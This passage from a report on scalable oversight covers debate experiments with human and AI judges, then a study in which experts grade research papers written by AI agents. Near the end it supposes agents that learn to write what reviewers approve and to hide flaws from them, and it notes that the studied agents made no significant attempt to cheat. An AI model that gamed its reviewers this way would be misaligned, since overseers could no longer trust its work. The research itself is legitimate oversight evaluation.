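| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of several judges | 46% | 65% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had only about 90 and 80 judges, so a 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve.

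The human judges' final accuracy of 58% isn't much better than guessing, partly because so many of them started with false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues used as a weaker judge, got 85% right before reading any debate. A developer who only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask Claude Sonnet 4 than to hold debates in front of these people. Debate is more useful when the developer doesn't trust any model's own answer, which is the situation it was designed for.

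The title's contrast between people and models may partly reflect how accurate the judges were at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after hearing both sides, though the drop may be due to chance. A judge that starts at 85% has much less to gain and more to lose than one that starts near 50%. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, which put their starting accuracy near 50%, two of five leading models improved significantly.

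Two findings could help a developer get more from human judges. First, judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, although only 28% of the judgements remained. Second, combining judges' votes worked at least as well as having them discuss the question. Judges who talked to one another after reading a debate were no more accurate afterwards, which suggests that a developer can save time by combining separate verdicts.

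These experiments still use short questions with known answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments of an automated research project.

### Researchers who judge an agent's project

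In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), experts judged entire research projects carried out by AI agents. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

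The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

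The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

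A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The humans' advantage was therefore smallest in noticing faults and larger in knowing which faults were fatal and what to do about them. It is unclear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

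Two projects are enough to show that this skill profile exists. An agent can carry out days of technical work and still misjudge what the work is worth, and an expert can confidently recognise the failure. When the second project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same faults appeared, so they are less likely to have come from one model or its tools.

Two projects are too few to show how common the profile is. If agents succeeded at half of all such questions, they would fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design. They published most of the material so that others can check their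 interpretation. They also plan to test stronger models, and the human lead in judgement measured in mid-2026 may not last.

The study also did not measure whether people are worse than the agents at execution. No human engineer did the same work under the same limits, so the study shows only that the agents could do the work without help. The original authors had spent months on their questions and used far more computing time on their experiments than the agents did.

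Those months also made them unusually good overseers. Most people who review an agent's project will not have answered the same question themselves, and the debate and sandwiching experiments suggest that people without that knowledge do much worse. The papers were also easy to reject because the agents reported their negative results honestly, and the researchers found no significant attempt to cheat. A harder test would use agents that had learned to write what reviewers approve, and would mix sound papers with ones that have a well-hidden flaw.
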